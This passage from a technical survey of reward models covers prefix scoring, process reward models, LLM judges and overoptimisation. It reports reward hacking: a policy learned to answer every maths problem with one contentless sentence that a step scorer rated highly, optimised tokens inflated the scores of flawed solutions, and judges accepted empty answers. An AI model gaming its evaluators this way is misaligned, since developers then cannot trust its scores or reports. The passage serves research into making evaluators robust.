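The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows whose methods both take the top-rated token, and these tie on dialogue. ARGS beats unguided sampling on all three tasks, so the whole-answer model's prefix scores were of some use there. Best-of-10, which scores only complete responses, wins clearly on two tasks but requires more computation.

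### Do prefix scores predict final scores?

Nikulkov read reward models' scores halfway through both responses in a pair. Seven ordinary reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters ranked 84 to 94% of held-out pairs correctly from the whole responses, but only 48 to 60% from the first halves. Only the two largest models reached 60%.

Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, tracked scores sentence by sentence in responses to 100 prompts and found that they fluctuated sharply. In one answer about estimating variance, the sentence introducing the formula lowered the score by 6.1 points. Two lines later, the score rose by 4.1 as the answer began to explain the symbols. An early-rejection rule that checked the score after the first of these sentences might have discarded a good draft. The team also compared the score after one third of the text with the final score for many responses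 to a single prompt. The two barely correlated, even when the team moved the cut to the end of a meaningful segment.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025). They divided responses of up to 128 tokens into blocks of 32 and scored them with an older DeBERTa reward model, using 50 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which depends only on rank order, rose from 0.42 to 0.84.

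A score can swing widely between sentences and still correlate highly with its final value near the end of the response, partly because later prefixes contain most of the final text. By the end of the third of four blocks, the prefix contains at least three quarters of the response. Even a score that changed by independent random steps of the same typical size in each block would have correlations of 0.50, 0.71 and 0.87 with its final value after one, two and three blocks.

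The other reason is that Quamar and colleagues appear to have computed the correlation across prompts, where a(x), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, raises or lowers the partial and final scores together. If a(x) varied as much as the rest of the score, and the rest of the partial score were uncorrelated with the rest of the final score, the correlation would be 0.5 across prompts but zero within any one prompt. Guided decoding and early rejection choose among drafts for the same prompt, so they depend on the within-prompt correlation. Qiu and colleagues measured that correlation, though for one prompt and a different reward model.

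The same disagreement appears when the scores are used to guide generation. TreeBoN grows responses as a tree, repeatedly extending the best partial drafts and dropping the others. When an ordinary reward model chose the drafts, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's responses to those from best-of-128 in 51 to 53% of cases, which is about chance. The team then switched to an implicit reward model, which sums one score per token, and gave earlier tokens more weight. With the same amount of compute, the win rate rose to 64% for responses of up to 192 tokens and 62% for up to 384, but was only 51% for up to 768. In Nikulkov's tests, implicit models also did better than ordinary ones on fragments, ranking 74 to 80% of half-responses correctly, but they were less accurate on whole responses.

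Quamar and colleagues, however, got good results with their ordinary DeBERTa model by choosing the best candidate for each block and sampling the most candidates at the start. On the harmlessness prompts, guided responses from Llama-3.1-8B beat unguided ones 78% of the time, compared with 69% for best-of-30 with the same compute. Harmlessness may be an easy case, because the opening words often determine whether the model will refuse.

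### What the first half of a response reveals

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested how much of the evidence for a preference lies near the start of a response. They cut the responses in four preference datasets to a fraction of their length, trained Gemma-2B reward models on what remained, and tested the models on the complete responses in RewardBench.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
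|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Reward models trained on half of each response were about as accurate overall as those trained on full responses, or more accurate. The pattern also holds for SHP, whose responses were written by people, so it isn't just a result of how language models write. On separate UltraFeedback tests of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, average accuracy was 88% with either full or half responses and 71% with only the first tenth.

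Accuracy in individual categories rose and fell by large amounts that the totals don't show. With the Skywork data, cutting responses to 40% of their length lowered accuracy on Chat from 81% to 70% and raised it on Reasoning from 70% to 81%. With RLHFlow, halving the responses raised Reasoning accuracy from 60% to 84%. The location of the evidence does not easily explain such a large gain from less text. The endings may have contained a misleading cue, or results may vary a lot between training runs.

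The experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that the first half of a response often contains evidence of which response annotators preferred. They trained on fragments and tested on whole answers, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on whole answers can score fragments. Nikulkov's ordinary models, trained on full responses from the same Skywork dataset, were close to guessing on half-responses, so their scores did not reflect the evidence already in the text.

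Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data produces shallow alignment, which may raise benchmark scores while moving further from what people value. A reward model trained only on openings gets no pairs in which a good start leads to a wrong conclusion.

### Training prefix scores to agree with final scores

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) call a reward model score-consistent if, whenever it scores one response at least as high as another, it also scores each prefix of the first at least as high as the second's prefix of the same length. They prove that guided search with a score-consistent model finds the response the model scores highest. Ordinary reward models fall far short of score consistency. On helpfulness and harmlessness data, the preferred response had the higher-scoring prefix in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50.

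However, perfect consistency is too strict a requirement. A prefix that can lead to both an excellent and a terrible answer would have to score at least as high as the opening of a mediocre answer, but no higher, so the two would have to tie. With enough ties, the scores can't guide the search. The expected final score avoids this problem because it averages over endings instead of requiring the same order for all of them.

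The SP-PRM method is designed for partial consistency. It cuts each preference pair at several random points and gives the fragments the label of the whole responses. A second reward model, trained on whole responses, then scores each pair of fragments. If the scores contradict the label, the method drops the pair. Otherwise, it weights the pair by 1/H, where H is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the preference probability implied by the scores. A gap of 0.2 points between the two scores gives a weight of about 1.5, and a gap of 3 points gives 5.2.

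Using a reward model trained on whole answers to check fragments seems circular. Xie and colleagues justify it by showing that, at every length tested, such models agree with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 more than 65% of the time about which fragment is better. But that comparison concerns how good the fragments are as they stand, not how the responses will end. The check does seem to help, since guided decoding without it produced cooking instructions that ended in "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

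After training, the preferred response had the higher-scoring prefix in about 65% of pairs at 50 tokens. At 5 tokens the figure was above 55%, little different from before. Accuracy on the GSM8K school maths problems improved in every setting:

| Method | 1B model: original → SP-PRM | 3B model: original → SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token (ARGS) | 45.5% → 52.5% | 55.0% → 61.0% |
| Chunk by chunk (beam search) | 57.5% → 61.0% | 65.5% → 68.0% |
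| Best of 8 | 50.5% → 61.0% | 62.0% → 68.0% |

Without guidance, the two language models scored 54.0% and 61.5%, so token-by-token guidance lowered their scores when it used the original reward model and did not improve them when it used SP-PRM. The gains for best-of-8 are as large as any in the table, even though best-of-8 scores only complete answers. Some of the improvement must therefore come from better scoring of whole answers, perhaps because SP-PRM gave the reward model extra training on maths.

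Nikulkov's method trains the reward model to predict the expected final score at each token. It adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss, one for the squared difference between each token's score and the final score, and one for the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' scores. Predicting the average minimises squared error, so the best prediction for an unfinished response is its expected final score. Gradients from the penalties do not flow through the target scores, which keeps the final score from drifting towards the earlier ones.

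| Base model | Whole responses, standard → with penalties | First halves, standard → with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% → 84.2% | 48.0% → 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% → 86.5% | 52.3% → 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% → 90.4% | 52.0% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% → 92.5% | 51.1% → 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% → 93.6% | 60.1% → 88.9% |

The penalties barely reduced accuracy on whole responses. Accuracy on first halves rose most for large models and only five points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. In further tests, the scores still only approximated the expected final score, with smaller errors for longer prefixes. That expectation is over continuations in the training data, so it could become wrong as a policy changes. However, Nikulkov found that such a change affected accuracy on half-responses no more than accuracy on whole ones.

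A related method ties neighbouring scores together more strongly when the next token was predictable, on the grounds that a predictable token adds little information about the ending. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 73.0% to 75.8%. Learning from prefixes may therefore make the scores of finished responses more accurate too.

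### Answers cut off at a length limit

When an answer reaches its length limit, there is no continuation to predict, so the reward model should score the fragment as it stands. There is little direct evidence on whether reward models penalise the missing ending, which is a separate question from whether their prefix scores are good forecasts.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had five generative judges grade 35 truncated and 365 complete feedback responses that small language models wrote for dental hygiene students. All five judges gave the truncated responses lower marks for following instructions, but one rated them slightly higher for completeness. The two groups contained different responses, so differences other than truncation could have affected the marks. Cutting the same response at several points would better isolate the effect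 of truncation.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removes parts of the same input, including the question and some solution steps. Deleting the whole question generally changed the score less than deleting parts of the solution. The comparison used the absolute size of the change, so it shows that scores are sensitive to missing steps but not whether they rise or fall.

Developers can detect a truncated response without the reward model, because it lacks the end-of-text marker. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, gives every such response a fixed reward of −0.5 and grades only complete ones against its rubric. A penalty like this can punish good responses that reached the length limit. In Skywork's training, where the reward depended on the final answer, a truncated response usually got zero even if it would have ended correctly.

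The reinforcement learning algorithm DAPO avoids this by leaving truncated responses out of the training signal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a gentler option, a penalty that grows as a response nears the length limit. If the penalty starts at 6,000 tokens and the limit is 8,000, a 7,000-token response receives half the maximum penalty. Skywork's team tried several ways of excluding truncated responses, but found that penalising them made answers shorter at the same quality and did not hinder later training with longer limits.

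## Evaluators that grade reasoning steps or write a verdict

Process reward models are designed to score unfinished solutions. Given a problem and the first few steps of a solution, they output a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. Liu and colleagues explain that the number's meaning depends on whether the model was trained on value labels, which give the chance of reaching the right answer, or correctness labels, which record whether the step itself is right. To produce a value label, developers have a language model finish the solution several times and record the fraction of attempts that succeed, so 12 successes in 16 attempts give a label of 0.75. The two kinds of label can disagree, because a true but useless remark is correct without bringing the answer any closer, and an incorrect step may do little harm if the next step repairs it.

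With r for the score and q̂ for the label, the usual loss is

loss = −q̂ log r − (1 − q̂) log(1 − r)

This is smallest when r equals q̂. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, it therefore fixes the level of each score.

To rank whole solutions, developers turn the step scores into one number. If three steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the last score is 0.8, the minimum is 0.3 and the average is 0.67. The last score suits value labels because it already takes the earlier steps into account, while the minimum suits correctness labels because one wrong step can make the whole solution wrong.

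Averaging lets padding hide a bad step. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, show that adding m steps with average score ū to k steps with average score r̄ changes the average by

m / (k + m) · (ū − r̄)

Three extra steps that each score 0.95 would raise the average in the example from 0.67 to 0.81, but the minimum would stay at 0.3. Shihab and Afrin searched for edits that made a correct school maths solution wrong but raised its score. Padding produced 44 such edits when they averaged the step scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and one when they took the minimum. Taking the minimum does not protect against an edit that rewrites the low-scoring step.

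### What makes a step unfamiliar

A process reward model may meet a new kind of problem, or a policy that writes differently from the one behind its training data, for example in long exploratory passages with false starts. With value labels, the score can also be wrong for a familiar problem in a familiar style, because a weaker policy is less likely to finish the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this effect from the model's own error:

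r(c) − q₂(c) = [r(c) − q₁(c)] + [q₁(c) − q₂(c)]

Here c is the problem together with the steps so far, q₁ is the chance that the labelling policy finishes correctly, and q₂ is the same chance for the current policy. Suppose the model scores a step at 0.85, but the labelling policy would succeed 80% of the time and the current policy 40%. The score is then 0.45 too high. The model's own error accounts for 0.05 of that, and the difference between the policies accounts for the other 0.40. More labels from the labelling policy could remove only the 0.05.

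A difference in ability between the models continuing a solution doesn't affect correctness labels, because whether a step is right doesn't depend on which model continues from it. The difference also has no effect once a solution has stated its final answer, because nothing remains to finish. It therefore matters most in guided decoding, and hardly at all when developers rank complete solutions by the score of the last step.

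Qiao and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in maths problems with images. They built a process reward model on InternVL3-8B, a model that reads images and text, and left one collection of geometry problems out of its training data. When the labelling policy stayed the same, errors centred on zero for a familiar collection and were substantially larger for the geometry problems. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters finished the solutions instead, the scores were too high even on familiar problems, and more so on MathVision, an unfamiliar benchmark. The familiar problems are the cleaner test of ability because on MathVision the weak model also wrote the steps being scored, so the problems, the writing and the ability to finish all changed together.

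### Rewording, mismatched questions and invented premises

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how step scores respond to controlled edits. They used the last step's score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, because it estimates the chance of success, and the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, because it looks for the first wrong step. GPT-4o edited worked solutions in eight ways, four of which were meant to leave the reasoning unchanged. The team checked the edits automatically and inspected by hand those that moved a score by more than 0.5.

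| Edit | Average score change, Qwen 7B | Average score change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the wording shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder a step internally | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an invented premise | −0.78 | −0.15 |
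| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Wording had little effect on either model's scores. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that these models largely avoid the length and style biases of outcome reward models. The comparison is imprecise, however, because scores between 0 and 1 are compressed near the ends. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 looks negligible but corresponds to 0.7 points on the unbounded scale that a linear head uses, which could change a ranking.

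The models failed in opposite ways on the other edits, although the published figures for unrelated questions conflict. According to the text and plots, Skywork's score most often fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's usually stayed high, but the averages in the table put Qwen slightly ahead. The evidence for invented premises is more consistent. Qwen's score dropped by the full 1.0 for many solutions but barely moved for others, and Skywork's penalty was weaker overall.

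Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluent text and don't verify reasoning. Part of the pattern could instead follow from what each model learned to predict. In one of their examples, an invented premise assumes that two numbers exceed 20. If the solution never uses that premise, the step still contains an error, which Qwen should penalise, but the chance of a correct answer hardly changes, so Skywork's score need not fall much. In another case, a solution about someone's walk to work contradicts a question that gives a different distance, but contradicts nothing in a question about the length of a rope. A model that checks steps for errors could catch the wrong distance and miss that the solution answers a different question. That is still a serious gap in an evaluator, because a correct solution to another problem doesn't help the user.

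### Policies trained on step scores

Process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions. In one comparison that Liu and colleagues cite, process reward models reached 78.2% on competition maths and outcome reward models reached 72.4%, with 1,860 candidates per problem. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to write steps that score well without solving the problem.

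Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult US school competition. The only reward was the step score. They highlight a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs differed. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

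The low accuracy proves little by itself, because a policy this small rarely solves such problems, and even a perfect evaluator can't reinforce correct solutions that the policy never produces. The rise in the score is better evidence. Skywork's score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, so 0.8 is far too high for a policy that succeeds at most 4% of the time.

The Qwen run failed for a different reason. The policy ended up answering every problem with one sentence saying it would work step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a model that scores steps for errors rates it highly, and because it is the only step, the minimum score is high too. The score was arguably right by its own definition, but it didn't measure whether the policy had solved the problem.

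To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the team had the trained policy answer problems from AIME 2025 and then reworded its solutions. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 after rewording, so rewording removed 43% of the gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the policy seems to have learned wording that random edits seldom produce. The remaining 57% of the gain may not reflect better reasoning, because elaborate but wrong mathematics can also survive rewording.

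The team also optimised 100 tokens to raise each model's score and added them to flawed solutions. On eight solutions not used in the optimisation, the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92 for the small Skywork model and from 0.32 to 0.38 for the 7-billion-parameter version. For Qwen, it fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

### Adding a measure of reliability

A step score of 0.8 may be based on many similar training examples or almost none. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model called BetaPRM to output a second number that distinguishes these cases. They start from the fact that value labels are noisy. If a policy's true chance of success is 0.5, the share of successes in 16 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.125. A label of 0.625 would therefore not be unusual, but the standard loss still pulls the score towards it.

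BetaPRM instead predicts a probability distribution over the chance of success, with mean μ and concentration κ. Training makes the observed number of successes as probable as possible under that distribution. An extra penalty discourages high concentration when the mean disagrees with the label. The resulting uncertainty for a step is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

When μ is 0.8, σ is 0.18 if κ is 4 and 0.04 if κ is 99. To choose among solutions, Li and colleagues average μ over each solution's steps and subtract a penalty for the share of steps whose σ exceeds a threshold. Across four base models, this raised best-of-16 accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks, by 1.3 to 3.4 points compared with a standard process reward model. On MathVision, which Qiao and colleagues treat as unfamiliar, the gains were 1.7 to 4.3 points.

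BetaPRM addresses only the model's own error. Its training labels all come from sampled continuations, and κ contains no information about whether another policy could finish equally well.

Qiao and colleagues try to handle both errors with BayesianPRM. It has several scoring heads on one shared language model, each of which gives its own estimate r_m. A small network learns from held-out labels which heads to trust for a given step and assigns them weights w_m. This stage targets the model's own error. To counter overestimation for weaker policies, a second stage shifts weight towards the lower scores:

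w′_m ∝ w_m · exp(−r_m / β)

If two equally trusted heads give 0.9 and 0.5, setting β = 0.5 changes their weights to 0.31 and 0.69, and the combined score falls from 0.70 to 0.62. If both heads give 0.9, the score stays at 0.9, however weak the policy is. The second stage never measures the policy, so it can correct for a difference in ability only when the heads disagree. Two earlier methods that Qiao and colleagues discuss correct for this difference with a separate calibration set, which requires extra data but doesn't depend on disagreement.

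Qiao and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks, using InternVL3-8B to write and finish the solutions. As a baseline, they used majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model.

| Method | ECE, MathVision | ECE, average | Best-of-16 accuracy, MathVision | Best-of-16 accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | – | 33.2% | 54.3% |
| Standard process reward model | 32.1% | 25.7% | 32.6% | 55.0% |
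| BetaPRM | 37.8% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 21.0% | 18.6% | 35.9% | 56.5% |

On MathVision, the standard model chose slightly worse answers than a majority vote. BayesianPRM was better calibrated than the standard model and chose better answers, although its calibration error of 21% is still large. BetaPRM also chose better answers than the standard model but was less well calibrated. This is possible because the choice depends only on how the model ranks the candidates.

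We can learn little from these results about the problem that motivated the second stage, because this comparison didn't use the weak 2-billion-parameter policy. Removing either stage lowered MathVision accuracy by about 0.8 points, roughly the variation between training runs with different seeds. Both methods also use a fixed training set, which cannot contain every new kind of mistake. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) instead train a reward model against another model that learns to write convincing errors, and report a 5.3-point gain on unfamiliar problems.

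### Judges that accept empty answers

Generative judges can accept responses that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this finding to a reinforcement learning run that collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given each question and a reference answer, and decided whether the policy's response matched that answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and nearly all the responses were bare headings with no solution. The judge accepted about 90% of them.

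The team then gave a range of judges ten contentless responses, such as punctuation marks and phrases that only introduce a solution, so every acceptance was a false positive. The questions came from five benchmarks, three in maths and two in general reasoning.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
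| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (trained to check answers) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to check answers) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained to check answers) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

In reinforcement learning, a judge's highest false-acceptance rate matters more than its average, because the policy can settle on whichever response the judge accepts most often. If the judge accepts an empty response more often than the policy solves the problem, the empty response earns more reward than a real attempt. For a policy that solves 30% of problems, an acceptance rate above 30% is enough, and a judge can exceed that on one empty response even if its average is modest.

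Testing a judge on only one benchmark may miss the weakness. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on one general-reasoning benchmark but 28.2% on AIME problems. OpenAI o1 accepted 17.6% on the easier GSM8K maths problems but 0.4% on AIME. The weakness also isn't limited to the ten responses tested. Zhao and colleagues searched a large body of text for similar phrases, and GPT-4o accepted one of the phrases they found for 50% of the GSM8K questions. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current models.

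### Why a judge might accept nothing

Larger judges did not consistently produce fewer false positives. Within the Qwen2.5 family, false positives were lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model was still of little use because its verdicts hardly agreed with people's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question and compare the reference answer with their own solution rather than with the response. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this.

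Two other experiments are relevant to this explanation. In one, the team removed the question from the judge's input, leaving only the response and the reference answer. In the other, the judge reasoned step by step before each verdict, and the team took the majority of five verdicts.

| Judge and method | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, standard | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, no question | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
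| Qwen2.5 72B, with reasoning | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no question | 0.7% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with reasoning | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, standard | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |

False positives almost disappeared on maths when the question was removed, which left the judge nothing to solve. The smaller Qwen model's results with reasoning fit the explanation even better. It accepted most empty responses to easy school problems, about half on the harder MATH benchmark and very few on AIME, as expected if it accepted them mainly when it could solve the problem itself. Llama 3 70B, however, accepted empty responses most often on the hardest problems, most of which it could not have solved, so some judges must be accepting them for another reason.

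Removing the question isn't a general remedy. On NaturalReasoning, a benchmark of open-ended questions, it lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges also often need the question to decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with retraining. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as incorrect. They added these examples to the 160,000 used to train Multi-sub RM and trained a new judge from the same base model, Qwen2.5 7B. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new examples. The average false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, and the highest to 2.9%.

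Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on right and wrong answers, which had already reduced the rate from 12.6% for the base model to 1.1% for Multi-sub RM. The new examples mattered most on NaturalReasoning, where they cut the average from 5.2% to 0.7%. They did not make the judge reject good answers noticeably more often. On VerifyBench, a test of answer checking, its accuracy was 94.5%, against 95.0% for Multi-sub RM, and on the harder version it was 84.4%, against 82.5%.

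### Written evaluations compared with plain scores

Writing out an evaluation might help a model with unfamiliar tasks, because it can work through the response before scoring it. Liu and colleagues collect results from two studies that each trained a generative model and a score-only model from the same base model, then used both to guide or select a policy's answers. Four of the comparisons involve tasks outside the training data.

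| Unfamiliar task | Accuracy with score-only model | Accuracy with generative model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level physics) | 64% | 73% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62% | 66% |

The generative models did better on all four unfamiliar tasks, by an average of 5.4 points. They also did better on the five familiar tasks, by an average of 4.7 points, so most of their advantage is unrelated to unfamiliarity. The difference between the two averages is small, and it is even less meaningful because Liu and colleagues read many of the values from published graphs.

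Results on other kinds of shift are mixed. Generative judges handled Gureja and colleagues' translated version of RewardBench better than models with linear heads did, but a linear-head model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro on very long inputs. In both comparisons, the evaluators also had different base models.

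## Selecting or training on the score

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour the responses that score highest, which itself shifts the distribution of responses. Each score combines true quality with some error, so favouring high scores also favours positive errors. High-scoring responses therefore tend to be overrated, even if the errors average zero across all responses.

### Why the winner is overrated

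Suppose a policy writes four answers to one prompt, and the reward model's errors on them add up to zero.

| Answer | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.0 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Best-of-4 picks C, which the model overrates by 1.2 points. The best answer, A, comes third.

Selection usually does better than this. Let true quality follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the reward model add an independent error with the same distribution. With both means at zero, the expected quality of a response with a given score is

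expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the fraction is one half, so half of the winner's score is true quality and half is error. The only change in the last column of the next table is that one answer in 1,000 is faulty, with a true quality of −2 and a score of 8.

| N | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Average quality with rare faulty answers |
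|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

Independent normal noise slows the improvement but never reverses it. Doubling the standard deviation of the error would cut the quality of the highest-scoring of 16 answers from 1.25 to 0.79, but a larger N would still help. With the faulty answers, quality rises at first and then collapses as N grows, because a large batch usually contains a faulty answer, which always scores highest. The average score of the selected answer rises throughout.

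Reinforcement learning favours the same errors by making overrated responses more likely. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights each response by exp(r/β), where r is its score. At β = 0.5, a response that the reward model overrates by 2 points is therefore e⁴, or about 55, times more likely than it would be with an accurate score. Best-of-N selects only from what the starting policy writes, but each step of reinforcement learning samples from a policy that earlier steps have changed. After enough steps, the policy may write text unlike anything the annotators compared.

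### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality during this process would take a very large number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used this gold model to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

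Gold reward rose and then fell, along a different curve for each method:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constant α governs the early gains, and β governs how strongly they reverse. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) For best-of-N, the standard formula for the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

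With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gain is 1. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, which would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. A developer using best-of-N with these constants would see the gain shrink long before it reached zero.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), which for the same constants is about 20, or 400 nats. The two peaks aren't comparable, because Gao and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each method. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score instead of KL, though reinforcement learning reached a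 somewhat higher peak gold score.

The best-of-N formula, chosen using results for N up to 1,000, also fit results for N up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Both curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 defined a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55.

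Since independent normal noise can't make quality fall, something else must cause the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses leaving the proxy's training distribution, where a cue such as length may no longer correlate with quality. They link this to the β term, and ordinary noise to a lower α. This is their interpretation of the fitted curves, and they did not test it separately.

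### The effects of size and data

Larger reward models overoptimise less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell steadily as the proxy grew, for both methods, and in reinforcement learning α hardly changed. A smaller β makes the peak later and higher. In the best-of-N illustration, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 2.5 and raises the gain there from 1 to 1.25. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) both summarise the result as less overoptimisation with larger reward models.

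Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it performed better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

More training data also helped, though the constants did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the results, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved them substantially.

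Developers can also stop optimising part-way, collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. If the constants stay the same and the distances d add up, splitting the optimisation into k equal rounds raises the final gold reward by βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve but did not test it experimentally. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

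The gold model makes these effects measurable, but the curves don't cover errors that real annotators may introduce into the labels, such as preferring an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods, even though the policy never produces responses for a reward model to score during training. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants (IPO and SLiC) with seven settings of the KL constraint. In place of gold reward, they used how often GPT-4 preferred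 a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

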